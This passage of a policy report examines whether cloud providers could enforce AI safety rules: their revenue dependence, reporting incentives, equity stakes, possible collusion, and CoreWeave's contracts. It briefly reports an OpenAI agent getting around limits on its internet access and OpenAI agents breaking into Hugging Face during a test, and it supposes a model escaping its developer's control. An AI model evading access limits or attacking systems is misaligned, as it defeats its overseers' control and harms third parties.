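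Microsoft's own figures provide a check on Jefferies. In January, Microsoft said OpenAI accounted for 45% of its $625 billion backlog (The Decoder, *Nearly half of Microsoft's commercial contract backlog is tied to OpenAI*, 2026). In July it gave only growth rates, but these are enough to calculate OpenAI's minimum share. The backlog had grown 84% in a year to $678 billion, so the total a year earlier was about $368 billion. Excluding OpenAI, it had grown 25%. Even if none of the earlier backlog was OpenAI's, other customers could account for at most $368 billion × 1.25, or $460 billion. That leaves at least $218 billion, or 32%, for OpenAI.

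Amazon's two percentages differ widely because most of the money isn't due yet. A rule that shut down both developers would barely have affected AWS's sales in the spring of 2026, but it would have eliminated almost half of the contracted revenue Amazon was building for. Jefferies expected the two developers' share of AWS revenue to reach 12% to 18% by the third quarter.

A cloud provider earns revenue from its backlog only if the customer pays. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), a tally of announced contracts, classifies $441.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments as non-cancellable. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cites a similar, earlier Reuters figure, which put Anthropic's expected computing costs at $518 billion or more over a decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable or payable regardless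 of use. Some contracts are less binding; for example, either side can cancel SpaceX's agreement to supply Anthropic, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

These commitments protect providers from a pause in training as long as Anthropic can pay. A limit on inference could be more serious, because Anthropic's customers aren't bound by similar commitments. The company warned that slower growth could increase the risk of default, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* (2026). A rule that cut its sales could therefore eventually leave providers with unpaid bills.

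Anthropic could keep paying for some time from its cash alone. thezvi puts that cash at $131 billion. If Anthropic paid 80% of the $518 billion in equal instalments over ten years, it would owe about $41 billion a year, and the cash would last just over three years with no revenue and no other expenses. The real payments won't be equal. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reported that SpaceX alone would charge about $3.1 billion a month once it had delivered all the promised capacity.

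It is harder to judge how secure OpenAI's commitments are, because the company has made no public filing and AIStockWire found no disclosed cancellation terms for most of OpenAI's contracts.

### Liability

Some laws could let victims sue a cloud provider that ignored signs of dangerous use. Victims would have good reason to sue the provider as well as the developer, because a large cloud provider usually has more money. Anthropic has already told investors that it could be sued over harm caused by its models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* (2026).

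A provider that acts too quickly and cuts off a customer by mistake may also face a claim for compensation for the interruption. AIStockWire notes that Anthropic can leave its contracts with Amazon, Google and Microsoft if the provider commits a material breach and doesn't remedy it. A wrongful suspension could therefore put tens of billions of dollars at risk, depending on the contract's wording and whether the law protects providers that act in good faith.

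### When does it pay to report a violation?

Suppose a provider discovers that a customer is secretly training a model above a legal threshold. All the figures in this example are invented. If the provider reports the customer, the regulator stops the run and the provider loses $800 million in profit. If it stays silent, it keeps the profit but faces a probability p of being caught and paying a penalty F. A provider that cares only about money will report the violation if

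lost profit < p × F.

The fine F must exceed $8 billion if the probability of detection p is 10%, but about $890 million is enough if p is 90%. For comparison, Oracle's net income from June to August 2026 was $4.7 billion. Few regulators could impose an $8 billion fine for one unreported training run, so improving detection would probably be more practical than increasing the fine.

The result changes a lot with the terms of the deal.

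| Change to the invented example | Penalty needed if p = 10% | Penalty needed if p = 90% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No change | $8bn | $890m |
| The customer must pay anyway, which preserves $600m of the profit | $2bn | $220m |
| The customer leaves for good, so the total lost profit is $4bn | $40bn | $4.4bn |
| The provider loses $3bn of other business if it is caught | $5bn | None |

A spending commitment reduces what a provider loses by reporting a customer, provided that the customer still has to pay after the provider or regulator stops the work. If the customer doesn't have to pay, the provider has more to lose from a large contract than from a small one. A shortage of chips also reduces the loss. Oracle said it had renewed or resold every GPU whose contract expired from June to August 2026 for 20% more than before, and most of those chips were at least four years old. A provider that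 can resell its chips on such terms may lose little by giving up a customer, or even gain.

Reputation can encourage or discourage reporting. Customers and governments may abandon a provider that hid a violation, but other customers may leave one that reports too readily. If reporting cost the provider another $400 million in profit because nervous customers left, the penalty needed to deter hiding a violation with a 10% chance of detection would rise from $8 billion to $12 billion.

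A provider that hopes to sell to the same developer for years has more to lose by reporting it, as in the third row of the table, but it also has to keep the violation secret for longer. If the regulator has a 10% chance of discovering the violation each year, the chance that it does so within ten years is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. The penalty needed then falls to about $1.2 billion, if the evidence survives and the regulator can still impose the full fine.

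The formula assumes that the provider knows about the violation. If the law punishes only providers that knew of a violation, a provider can avoid punishment by not looking closely, for instance by setting its workload classifier to raise few alarms.

### Who paid when OpenAI paused its training?

OpenAI paused some of its own work twice in 2026. In August it announced a pause in some training runs over cybersecurity concerns, as Deutscher reported in *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs* (2026). The pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI delayed its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August. In September, Press Trust of India reported a wider pause after one of OpenAI's agents got around limits on its internet access. This pause covered other training, evaluation and tool-using inference for OpenAI's most capable models.

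These pauses are a useful test of what happens to a cloud provider's income when a very large customer suddenly needs less computing, although no government ordered them and no cloud provider enforced them.

Microsoft's results show no sign of damage. It received $10 billion from OpenAI from July to September, the quarter that included both pauses, compared with $24.1 billion in the whole previous financial year. Azure grew 48%, above the roughly 45% Microsoft had forecast in July. But Infobae notes that Microsoft didn't separate OpenAI's cloud bill from its revenue-share payments, so the total could hide a temporary drop in computing use. OpenAI also owed Microsoft $7.2 billion at the end of September, up from $6 billion in June. The increase is about what one would expect from a growing customer and isn't evidence of missed payments.

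Oracle is a more direct test, because OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, at Oracle's site in Abilene, Texas. Oracle said its GPU utilisation was 97.9% from June to August, which includes the August pause but not the September one. 龙's account of the call doesn't define utilisation. If it means the share of chips rented to customers, chips that OpenAI paid for but left idle would count as used.

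If the figure means the share of time that chips were running, 2.1% of total chip time went unused that quarter. Two weeks is about 15% of the quarter, so even if the pause caused all of the unused time, it could have idled at most about 14% of Oracle's GPUs for the full two weeks, assuming the number of chips stayed constant.

No public information shows how much capacity, if any, went unused or who paid for it. OpenAI may have moved the chips to other work, such as serving users. Neither Microsoft nor Oracle reported a loss from the pauses, and no other provider is known to have reported one.

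That doesn't rule out a small loss. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that the numerical thresholds for what companies must disclose about a customer are based on a full year or a single transaction. The loss from two weeks of idle chips could easily fall below them.

Investors can react to news about an AI company well before its suppliers report any effect on their own results. On 8 October 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was approaching $50 billion, compared with a figure of about $70 billion that had been circulating. CoreWeave's shares fell 8% that day and Oracle's fell 6%, although the gap between the two figures came mostly from different ways of counting sales through cloud partners. A rule that actually reduced OpenAI's sales could presumably cause a larger fall, making it more expensive for OpenAI's suppliers to raise money.

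The pauses also came at a good time for providers. Microsoft said in July that demand exceeded supply and that it quickly sold any extra capacity. The shortage may not be universal, though. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* quotes brokers who say some AI startups have been quietly trying to get rid of rented servers they don't need. In a glut, or in a pause that lasted months, a provider would find it much harder to replace a customer like OpenAI.

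### How a safety rule can help a provider

Cloud providers would benefit from fewer security incidents because they run many customers' work in the same data centres, so an attack that begins with one customer may spread to others or interrupt their service. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. A rule that made every developer contain its agents properly would protect providers from similar attacks, and they wouldn't have to persuade each customer to pay for the precautions.

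Providers can also make money from safety. Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella concluded from the Hugging Face attack that customers shouldn't depend on a single model, because it might refuse to help repair damage caused by another. Microsoft has a commercial interest in that advice because it offers more than 11,000 models. It also sells tools for monitoring AI systems. Its Purview software had audited over 50 billion interactions with its Copilot assistant to meet customers' compliance obligations, up nearly 360% in a year. If a safety rule required more audits, Microsoft could sell more of these tools.

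Trust is especially valuable in public contracts. NHS England is introducing Copilot for 505,000 clinicians and staff, in what Microsoft calls the largest healthcare deployment of its kind. Government buyers can insist on records, audits and secure facilities, and a provider that already has these because of a safety rule can bid at a lower price. There is little evidence so far of how many contracts providers win this way.

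Compliance costs can also help large providers by taking up a larger share of their smaller rivals' revenue. The hypothetical $50 million compliance team would cost Microsoft 0.02% of its cloud revenue, but it would cost a provider with $1 billion in revenue 5%. The gap would be narrower in practice, because a small provider has fewer customers to check, and a high compute threshold could exempt it altogether.

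A pause in frontier training would also affect some providers much more than others. Nearly 90% of Microsoft's cloud revenue in the year to June 2026 came from customers other than frontier developers, while Oracle has large debts and depends heavily on OpenAI. Microsoft could survive a strict rule that would put Oracle in serious difficulty, and might gain customers as a result.

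## What changes when the provider owns part of its customer or builds its own models?

Selling computing power already gives a cloud provider a reason to be lenient with a large customer. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also own shares in developers they supply, and all three build models that compete with those developers' products. A provider that owns shares has more to lose if it reports the developer, but also if the developer's model causes a disaster. And when a company trains its own models on its own chips, there is no outside provider to report anything.

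### How investment comes back as cloud revenue

A provider that invests in an AI developer often gets much of the money back as payment for computing. Suppose it buys $10 billion of shares in a developer, which agrees to spend $8 billion of the money on the provider's cloud. If that service costs $5 billion to deliver, the provider's net outlay is $7 billion ($10 billion − $8 billion + $5 billion). It then owns shares it bought for $10 billion and can report $8 billion in sales.

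*Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission, calls this circular spending and suggests that it may limit the provider's potential losses. One provider similarly noted in internal documents that if the developer ran out of money, the provider could rent the hardware to others or use it itself.

At least one provider said publicly that its investment was separate from its cloud contract, and that different teams had negotiated them. But FTC staff found documents suggesting that several of the companies saw the two as linked. One provider put a large cloud commitment first on its list of strategic reasons for a partnership.

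The cloud contracts have outgrown the investments since the FTC's report. At that time, Anthropic's publicly known spending commitments were at least $4 billion to Amazon and $3 billion to Google. By October 2026 they were at least $110 billion and $114.5 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Amazon's investments and pledges total about 30% of what Anthropic must pay it. Google's total about 38% of what Anthropic must pay Google, and Microsoft's total about 5% of what OpenAI must pay Microsoft.

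So even if the providers invest everything they have pledged, developers have to get most of the money to pay for cloud services from customers or other investors. A provider can't protect its cloud revenue from a strict safety rule just by continuing to invest.

### The current terms

| | Microsoft and OpenAI | Amazon and Anthropic | Google and Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invested | Over $13bn | About $18bn, with up to $15bn more | About $23bn, with up to $20bn more |
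| Stake | About 27% (October 2025) | 14.7% (projected after listing) | 13.7% (projected after listing) |
| Committed spend | $250bn | At least $110bn through April 2036 | At least $114.5bn through 2033 |
| Income from the developer's sales | A capped share of OpenAI's revenue until 2030 | A fee on Claude sales through AWS | A fee on Claude sales through Google Cloud |
| Exclusivity | None, but products normally reach Azure first | None, but AWS is Anthropic's main training provider | None |
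| Board and voting rights | Gave up its board observer seat in 2024 | No votes, board seat or observer | Generally no votes |

Microsoft (2025) valued its stake in OpenAI at about $135 billion. In the same deal, OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, according to Neowin's *OpenAI goes multi-cloud as Microsoft agreement shifts to non-exclusive*. Microsoft also kept exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology until OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly AI that can match people at most kinds of work. Microsoft therefore had a financial interest in whether OpenAI's models were judged to be AGI, because it would lose its exclusivity once they were.

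The terms Microsoft (2026) announced in April removed this problem. OpenAI can now sell its products through any cloud, and Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence to them through 2032. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft no longer depend on technical progress. In return for giving up exclusivity, Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of revenue from the OpenAI products it resells, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026).

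In April 2026, Amazon invested $5 billion in Anthropic on top of an earlier $8 billion and offered up to $20 billion more, Anthropic announced. Amazon would own 14.7% of Anthropic and Google 13.7% if Anthropic's stock-market listing goes ahead as planned, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Amazon's agreement caps its stake at 12%, but Amazon can waive the cap. Its stake could reach 23.8% if it exchanged all its convertible notes (loans that it can turn into shares), according to Sostav's *Amazon и Google получат почти 30% Anthropic после IPO*.

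These stakes give the providers little formal control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by business partners. A company owned by Anthropic's founders will have 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and a trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic elects most of the board. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO* reports that Amazon has no board seat and can't send an observer.

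The conditions on future funding may matter more than votes. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes contracts that tie Amazon's funding to how much computing capacity Anthropic takes on, and Google's to how much revenue Anthropic earns. If a safety rule delayed a data centre or a product, Anthropic could miss a target and lose funding when it most needed it. Anthropic blacked out the targets in the published contracts, so outsiders can't tell how likely that is.

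The providers also earn fees when they resell Claude. These sales came to about $7.8 billion in the first half of 2026, or 48% of Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic's fees to all sales partners, including the cloud providers, rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier, when it spent $120 million in total on sales, marketing and partnerships. The fees were therefore at most about $2.8 billion, so the cloud providers kept no more than about 36% of what their customers paid for Claude.

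### What the competition authorities found

In January 2024, the FTC ordered Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to provide information about their partnerships. Its staff reviewed what the companies submitted through September of that year. The staff were studying competition, not safety, and didn't decide whether anyone had broken the law. Two commissioners dissented in part (Ferguson, 2025, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*).

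Some of the findings still matter for safety. The staff found that the partnerships gave providers far more information than an ordinary cloud contract would. Depending on the deal, a provider could see the developer's model specifications, training methods and testing processes, or its weekly revenue and customer numbers. At least one partnership let the companies place engineers in each other's teams. A provider with such access might be told what its customer is training, which it normally couldn't learn without looking at the code or data.

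The FTC also found that providers could influence developers without controlling them. At least one partnership let the provider's executives advise the developer, and at least one entitled the provider to advance notice of important decisions. In another case, the developer effectively couldn't release a new model through its own service before the model was on its partner's cloud. A provider with that right is involved in every major release, so a regulator could ask it to check each model before launch. But any delay by the provider would also delay the developer's own release.

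The UK's Competition and Markets Authority considered only whether the three partnerships counted as mergers it could investigate, and decided that none did. In September 2024 it found that Amazon's partnership with Anthropic fell below the legal size thresholds, partly because Anthropic's UK sales were too small. That November it found that Google had not gained "material influence" over Anthropic, the lowest level of control under UK merger law. In March 2025 it concluded that Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not gained actual control, so there was no new merger to review.

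These decisions are a poor guide to the partnerships in late 2026. Google's publicly reported investment in Anthropic was $2.55 billion when the FTC published its report, about a ninth of what it is now. Anthropic's sales have grown so much that they are unlikely to be too low for regulators to review a new deal. A provider can also have strong reasons to protect a developer even if it has no say in how the developer is run.

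### Would a part-owner help hide a violation?

Heim and colleagues argue that close ties between a provider and a developer create unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports. Amazon's 14.7% stake in Anthropic shows how large those incentives could be. According to Sostav, Anthropic is aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion, which would make the stake worth about $206 billion. If news of a violation reduced Anthropic's value by 10%, Amazon would lose about $21 billion on paper, far more than it could plausibly earn from hosting one training run.

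Collusion would also be easier between partners. Comparing a developer's report with its provider's records is useful to a regulator only if the two companies prepare them independently. Companies that already share engineers, forecasts and technical data could agree on a false account without much extra contact. The collusion could also be hard to detect, because the provider might accept a doubtful explanation of what a job was for, or describe a training run as inference, without changing its billing records.

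There is no well-known case of a cloud provider and a developer doing this to deceive a safety regulator. That is only weak evidence that they wouldn't, because providers have had few safety reports to falsify. The US duty to report large training runs fell on developers and ended in January 2025. The closest evidence is the FTC's finding that one provider's public account of its investment contrasted with several companies' internal documents. This suggests that companies may present these partnerships selectively, but it doesn't show whether they would lie to a regulator.

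Ownership can also give a provider a reason to speak up. Suppose that reporting a violation would destroy a share r of the developer's value. If the provider stays silent, there is a probability q of a disaster that destroys a share d. Assume for simplicity that a report prevents the disaster and that nobody else discovers the violation. To protect the value of its shares, the provider should report if

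r < q × d.

The size of the stake isn't in the formula because it multiplies both sides equally. A larger stake makes the provider care more about the outcome but doesn't change which choice is better for its shares. If a report would cut the developer's value by 10% and a disaster would cut it by 80%, the provider gains by reporting only when the chance of disaster is above 12.5%.

A part-owner could therefore be useful against an obvious and imminent danger, such as a model that is about to escape its developer's control. It would be much less useful for enforcing reporting rules, because a single unreported training run will rarely carry a risk of disaster close to 12.5%. These rules are meant to warn the government before anyone knows how dangerous a model is.

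The formula also leaves out harm to other people, which lowers the share price only if the developer has to pay for it or loses customers over it. Cloud revenue gives the provider another reason to stay silent. Once Anthropic's shares trade publicly, a provider that expects to sell its stake soon has less reason to worry about a disaster several years away.

An investor's better information could still prevent some accidents. When Microsoft gave up its seat on OpenAI's board, a company spokesperson said there would be regular stakeholder meetings, partly to improve collaboration on safety and security. But the FTC staff report describes mostly commercial uses of shared information, such as improving the provider's own models or planning its data centres, and gives no example of a provider using its access to stop an unsafe model.

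### Policing rivals and policing itself

Google supplies Anthropic with chips, owns part of it and competes with it through its Gemini models. If a law required Google to verify what Anthropic was training, Google's staff would learn when a rival was starting a large training run and roughly how big it was. Hindustan Times reported that Anthropic already warns investors that its cloud providers can see its pricing and commercial terms and could favour their own models.

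The FTC found evidence that providers value this kind of information. One said its partnership gave it a "multi-year crystal ball" into future infrastructure needs. Another planned to train its own models on the outputs of its partner's models. A safety law that gave providers more technical data about their customers would need to limit who could see it, or the data could easily reach the providers' own AI teams.

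Heim and colleagues expect their proposals to have a limited effect on competition, because the duties would apply only to the largest providers and to customers running very expensive jobs. This narrow scope spares small companies, but it offers little protection to the customers still covered, who are the most likely to compete with the provider's own models.

A provider could harm a rival without inventing a violation, by investigating every ambiguous signal from the rival's machines while accepting its own AI team's explanations for similar signals. Each decision might look reasonable, and a regulator would see the bias only by comparing how the provider had treated many similar jobs.

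A provider's stake in a rival can protect that rival from obstruction. If Google held up Anthropic's training without good reason, it would lose cloud revenue and reduce the value of its Anthropic shares. It would have less to lose by obstructing a competitor it didn't own part of. A provider may also have interests in several competing developers. Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, which promised to spend another $100 billion on AWS, according to Quartz (2026). Microsoft, which owns part of OpenAI, has agreed to buy Anthropic shares too. Investing in several developers gives a provider less reason to favour one of them and more reason to oppose a rule that would slow them all.

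A provider usually has limited information about what its customers train. When it trains its own model, it can read the code, inspect the training data and count every operation, but it has no reason to report itself. The law could also treat its models differently depending on how it sells them. Heim and colleagues' definition of a compute provider excludes services that only offer ready-made models, although they say similar duties could apply to those services if a government wanted. Without such duties, a provider might have to check a customer that trains on its chips but not the models it sells through its own platform.

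### When there is no outside provider

When a developer supplies its own compute, there is no invoice or contract to compare with what the developer reports. This applies to Google, Meta and SpaceX. SpaceX owns data centres and trains the Grok models, and it also sells capacity to Anthropic.

No public figure shows how much frontier training happens this way, but Epoch AI's data for the end of 2025 allow a rough estimate of the leading developers' total compute. If T is the share of the world's AI compute that all the leading developers use, O is OpenAI's share and A is Anthropic's, then

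self-supplied fraction = (T − O − A) ÷ T.

This assumes that OpenAI and Anthropic rent everything and the rest supply themselves. Epoch AI estimated O at 10% to 15% and thought T was probably below 50%. If T is 40%, O is 12.5% and A is 7.5%, the self-supplied fraction is (40 − 12.5 − 7.5) ÷ 40, or half.

T and A in that calculation are assumptions, and the result is sensitive to them. If T is between 35% and 45%, A is between 5% and 10%, and O is anywhere in Epoch AI's range, the result is between 29% and 67%. The calculation also includes compute used for inference. Google, for example, may use much of its compute to serve users, which would make its share of frontier training smaller than its share of chips. A reasonable guess is that between a third and two-thirds of frontier training has no independent provider, so a rule that relied only on cloud companies could miss about half of it.

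The line between renting and self-supply is also becoming less clear. Anthropic has $161.2 billion of equipment leases with the chip company Broadcom, more than it has promised to any single cloud provider. Rijo reports that, under a separate agreement, Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of chip rent in notes instead of cash. The notes normally carry 9% interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt instead of paying each quarter. As a lender, Broadcom therefore has a financial stake in Anthropic's success, much as the cloud providers do as shareholders.

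Whether these leases weaken oversight depends on who operates the machines. A cloud company that runs them can still collect the usual records. If Anthropic runs them, Broadcom will know how many chips it supplied but may know nothing about how Anthropic uses them.

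## What do cloud contracts let a provider do about unsafe AI?

A cloud provider that finds something dangerous on a customer's machines still needs the legal right to act. Most customers accept the provider's standard terms, which let it suspend them for many reasons. Frontier developers can negotiate their own contracts, which may have very different terms. If OpenAI uses CoreWeave's machines illegally, CoreWeave can't end their contract for that reason, and it can suspend the service for that reason only if the authorities require it.

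### What the standard terms allow

The comparison below uses the customer agreement that AWS (2026) updated on 1 June and the acceptable use policy that AWS (2021) updated in July. It also uses Microsoft's terms for online services, which include Azure, as posted in August 2026, and Google Cloud's terms from April 2026 and acceptable use policy from June 2026. CoreWeave, which specialises in renting out AI chips, has older public documents, its *Terms of Service* (2022) and *Acceptable Use Policy* (2021).

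| | AWS | Microsoft | Google Cloud | CoreWeave |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suspending a customer | At once, for a security risk, possible liability or a material breach | Only as far as reasonably necessary, usually with notice | After 24 hours for breaking the use policy, or at once in several cases | Whenever it decides in good faith that the customer broke the use policy |
| Looking at customer data | To run the service or obey the law | Set out in a separate data protection addendum | Also to investigate possible breaches of the use policy | Also to enforce its terms or protect the public |
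| Giving information to governments | When the law or a binding order requires it | Set out in the same addendum | When legal process requires it | Also when it suspects a customer of breaking the law |
| Changing the terms | Takes effect on posting | Usually applies from the next renewal | Usually takes effect 30 days after posting | At any time, for the use policy |
| Claims by outsiders | Customer covers claims over its use of the service | Customer covers claims over high-risk use, without limit | Customer covers claims over its data, applications and misuse | Customer is solely responsible for its data |

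Some of these documents have changed since. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, lists an AWS agreement dated 14 August 2026 that still lets AWS suspend a customer for a material breach. In September, ConductAtlas (2026) detected a Google Cloud update that widened the grounds for suspension to cover customers who deal dishonestly or try to avoid fees. That change protects Google's revenue and has little to do with AI safety.

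None of the four acceptable use policies bans training a dangerous model or requires a developer to test one, but all four prohibit illegal use. If a country requires developers to report large training runs, a developer that hides one has probably broken its cloud contract as well as the law. Without such a law, a provider would have to rely on broader wording. AWS bans using its services to promote "other serious harm", and CoreWeave bans content that creates a risk to public safety, although it's debatable whether a model's weights count as content.

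The policies fit an AI-driven cyberattack much better. Suppose a customer's agents break into another company's systems, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's in July 2026. AWS could suspend the customer as soon as it gave notice, because its terms cover security risks to "any third party". Microsoft bans attempts to gain unauthorised access to any network, and could act without notice if it thought the danger was urgent.

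Read literally, Google's terms let it suspend a customer immediately for breaking the use policy, even though they appear to give the customer 24 hours to fix the problem. The terms also list breaking the policy among their general restrictions, and Google may suspend a customer immediately for breaching those.

Under their standard terms, these providers face little legal risk if they mistakenly suspend an ordinary customer over a safety concern. AWS can keep charging the customer while the service is off. It accepts no liability for lost profits or for the service being unavailable, and it caps other damages at what the customer paid for the affected services over the previous 12 months. A start-up that pays AWS $2 million a year and loses $30 million in sales because of a wrongful suspension couldn't recover that $30 million under these terms. AWS and Google can also drop a customer for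 any reason with 30 days' notice.

### What CoreWeave gave up in its contract with OpenAI

CoreWeave's *Current Report on Form 8-K* (2025), a filing for investors, states that either CoreWeave or OpenAI may terminate their contract for cause. But the contract, which CoreWeave published in redacted form alongside the filing, rules out the causes that matter most for safety.

CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, which the two chief executives signed in May 2025, covers bare-metal computing, meaning that OpenAI gets physical machines and runs its own software on them. CoreWeave may suspend the service only if

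- a law enforcement order, subpoena or injunction expressly requires it;
- a regulator with authority over CoreWeave makes a legally binding demand;
- the two companies have agreed on a planned outage;
- an event outside CoreWeave's control prevents it from delivering; or
- OpenAI doesn't pay an undisputed bill.

If OpenAI uses the machines unlawfully or breaks the acceptable use policy, CoreWeave's "sole remedy" is indemnification, which means OpenAI must cover claims that others bring against CoreWeave. This liability has no cap, so OpenAI has a financial reason to comply. But the indemnity does nothing to stop an attack while it is happening, and it can't cover damage beyond what OpenAI can pay.

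CoreWeave kept more power in CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta, as the table shows.

| | Public terms | Meta | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May CoreWeave suspend the customer for misuse? | Yes, at its discretion | Yes, if the misuse threatens the security of its systems | No |
| Is breaking the use policy a breach of contract? | Yes | Yes | Indemnity is the only remedy |
| May it look at customer data? | Yes, to enforce its terms or protect the public | Only to provide the service or obey the law | Only to obey the law, after written notice |
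| Must it check the data for legal problems? | No | No | No, and it has no right to |

The security exception in Meta's contract would be useful against a runaway AI agent. If Meta's agents started attacking CoreWeave's network, CoreWeave could cut them off. If OpenAI's agents did the same, CoreWeave would have to ask OpenAI to stop them or request a suspension. OpenAI would very likely agree, since an attack on its supplier would hurt OpenAI too. But CoreWeave's other customers would depend on OpenAI to notice the problem, believe CoreWeave and act quickly.

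OpenAI had good reasons to want these terms. Its customers suffer if a supplier shuts down machines by mistake, and a supplier free to suspend service at will could use a doubtful safety concern to demand a higher price. A contract could prevent such abuse and still allow a short emergency suspension, as the one with Meta does.

These two contracts show that a provider's published terms can be a very poor guide to its power over a frontier developer. Both contracts come from one provider, so they aren't evidence of what Microsoft or Amazon has agreed with its largest customers.

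### Who pays when a government stops the work

OpenAI's payments to CoreWeave could depend on which of the two companies the government addresses.

If a regulator orders CoreWeave to stop supplying OpenAI, OpenAI doesn't have to pay for the missing service, unless OpenAI's own breach of the agreement was the sole cause of the order. CoreWeave would therefore lose money in an industry-wide pause but could keep charging if the regulator was punishing OpenAI for breaking the law.

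If the regulator instead orders OpenAI to stop training, CoreWeave can still supply the machines. OpenAI would probably have to keep paying for them even if they sat idle, because the force majeure clause, which covers events outside a company's control, doesn't excuse OpenAI from paying for a service that CoreWeave can provide.

CoreWeave would have much more reason to fight an order to stop supplying OpenAI than one telling OpenAI to stop training. CoreWeave (2025) put the total value of its OpenAI contracts at about $22.4 billion. If OpenAI paid that evenly over five years, a 90-day halt would affect about $1.1 billion in payments.

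CoreWeave could also lose the contract if a halt lasts long enough. The force majeure clause covers "government actions or restrictions". If such an event prevents CoreWeave from delivering for 30 days in a row, OpenAI may cancel the affected order and get back any prepayment for services it hasn't received.

To trigger the suspension clause, an AI safety agency would also need the legal power to make a binding demand of CoreWeave itself. An agency with authority only over developers couldn't trigger it with a warning, however alarming. A new law that merely permitted providers to suspend dangerous customers might not help either, because CoreWeave has promised OpenAI not to use its own judgement.

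Even then, CoreWeave has promised to tell OpenAI immediately why it suspended the service, where the law allows, and to restore the service as quickly as it can. If the suspension follows a law enforcement order, CoreWeave must also cooperate with OpenAI's reasonable requests for help in challenging the order. A provider that the state wants to use as an enforcer could therefore have to help the developer contest the state's order.

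AWS's standard terms give it much more freedom. It may terminate a customer's account immediately to comply with "requests of governmental entities", which, as worded, includes requests with no legal force. But it won't give a government the customer's content unless the law or a binding order requires it. An official could therefore persuade AWS to cut off a customer without being able to see the evidence against that customer.

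### When confidentiality becomes a reason not to look

Readings from the chips can show whether a customer is training a model, but a provider may have promised not to collect them. CoreWeave agreed to gather statistics and logs about OpenAI's service only to monitor CoreWeave's own performance, such as uptime, error rates and capacity utilisation. These records must not reveal OpenAI's data or confidential information.

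Utilisation figures might be enough for a rough count of operations. A workload classifier is harder to reconcile with the contract, because it is designed to find out what OpenAI is doing. CoreWeave has also promised not to try to derive the source code or algorithms of OpenAI's software. OpenAI could argue that detailed analysis of power use breaks that promise, since researchers have recovered parts of a model's design from power measurements.

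AWS may investigate a suspected breach of its acceptable use policy, but it is less clear whether it may examine customers' content to do so. It has promised to use that content only to provide the service or obey the law, and that promise takes precedence over the policy if the two conflict. Google avoids this ambiguity by reserving the right to review a customer's data and applications when it investigates a possible breach.

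The rules on voluntary reporting vary just as widely. CoreWeave may report an ordinary customer to a regulator if it reasonably suspects a crime, but it can't disclose OpenAI's confidential information without OpenAI's consent unless the law requires it. If the law does require disclosure, CoreWeave must try to warn OpenAI in time for OpenAI to object, and may then hand over only what its lawyers consider legally necessary. Under these terms, a vague legal duty to report would probably produce very short reports.

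Providers have good reason to promise strong confidentiality, because customers have real secrets to protect, including other people's personal data. But a provider can easily use that promise for its own benefit, first to win a developer's contract and then to tell legislators that a reporting rule would force it to betray its customers. These contracts already allow disclosures required by law, so a clear reporting duty wouldn't make the provider break them.

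### How providers can set safety rules without a law

AWS can change its customer agreement by posting a new version on its website. If it added a requirement to test AI agents before giving them internet access, every customer on the standard agreement would immediately have to comply or stop using AWS. A legislature might take years to pass the same rule, and the law would bind companies in only one country.

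Google made a similar but smaller change in October 2024, when it added a section to its suspension clause, according to a Google Cloud change log. In the April 2026 terms, that section covers automated tools that look for abuse of Google's generative AI services. If the tools detect a possible violation, Google may record and review the customer's prompts. Microsoft would find it harder to change its rules at short notice because it normally keeps a customer's terms fixed until the subscription renews, though it can set new terms for new features.

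Contracts can also reward safe behaviour. Microsoft offers to defend customers if someone sues them for copyright infringement over text or images that its AI produced. To qualify, the customer mustn't have disabled or evaded the product's safety systems. If those systems are configurable, the customer must also have applied every protection Microsoft lists. A company that ignores the list can still use the product but must pay for its own defence.

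Providers can also make customers responsible for the people they serve. AWS customers must immediately cut off any user they know is breaking AWS's rules. Google requires customers that mainly host other people's content to publish a policy on prohibited material, accept complaints and deal with them promptly. A provider could similarly require companies that host AI models to enforce the rules on users the provider never deals with.

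This approach works less well on customers with more bargaining power. Suppose AWS used its standard agreement to require an outside safety test for every training run above 10^26 operations. The few developers that do training runs that large might have negotiated the requirement out of their contracts, leaving it to apply to thousands of companies that will never do such a run. Rules about how companies use AI would cover far more of the activity they target.

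Contracts also do not usually oblige the provider to enforce its own rules. AWS "may" investigate a violation, and CoreWeave reserves the right to do so but "has no obligation". Providers need some discretion, because automatic suspensions would punish many innocent mistakes. But this wording also lets a provider suspend a small customer and overlook the same conduct by a large one, without breaking its contract with either.

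### How contracts move responsibility to the customer

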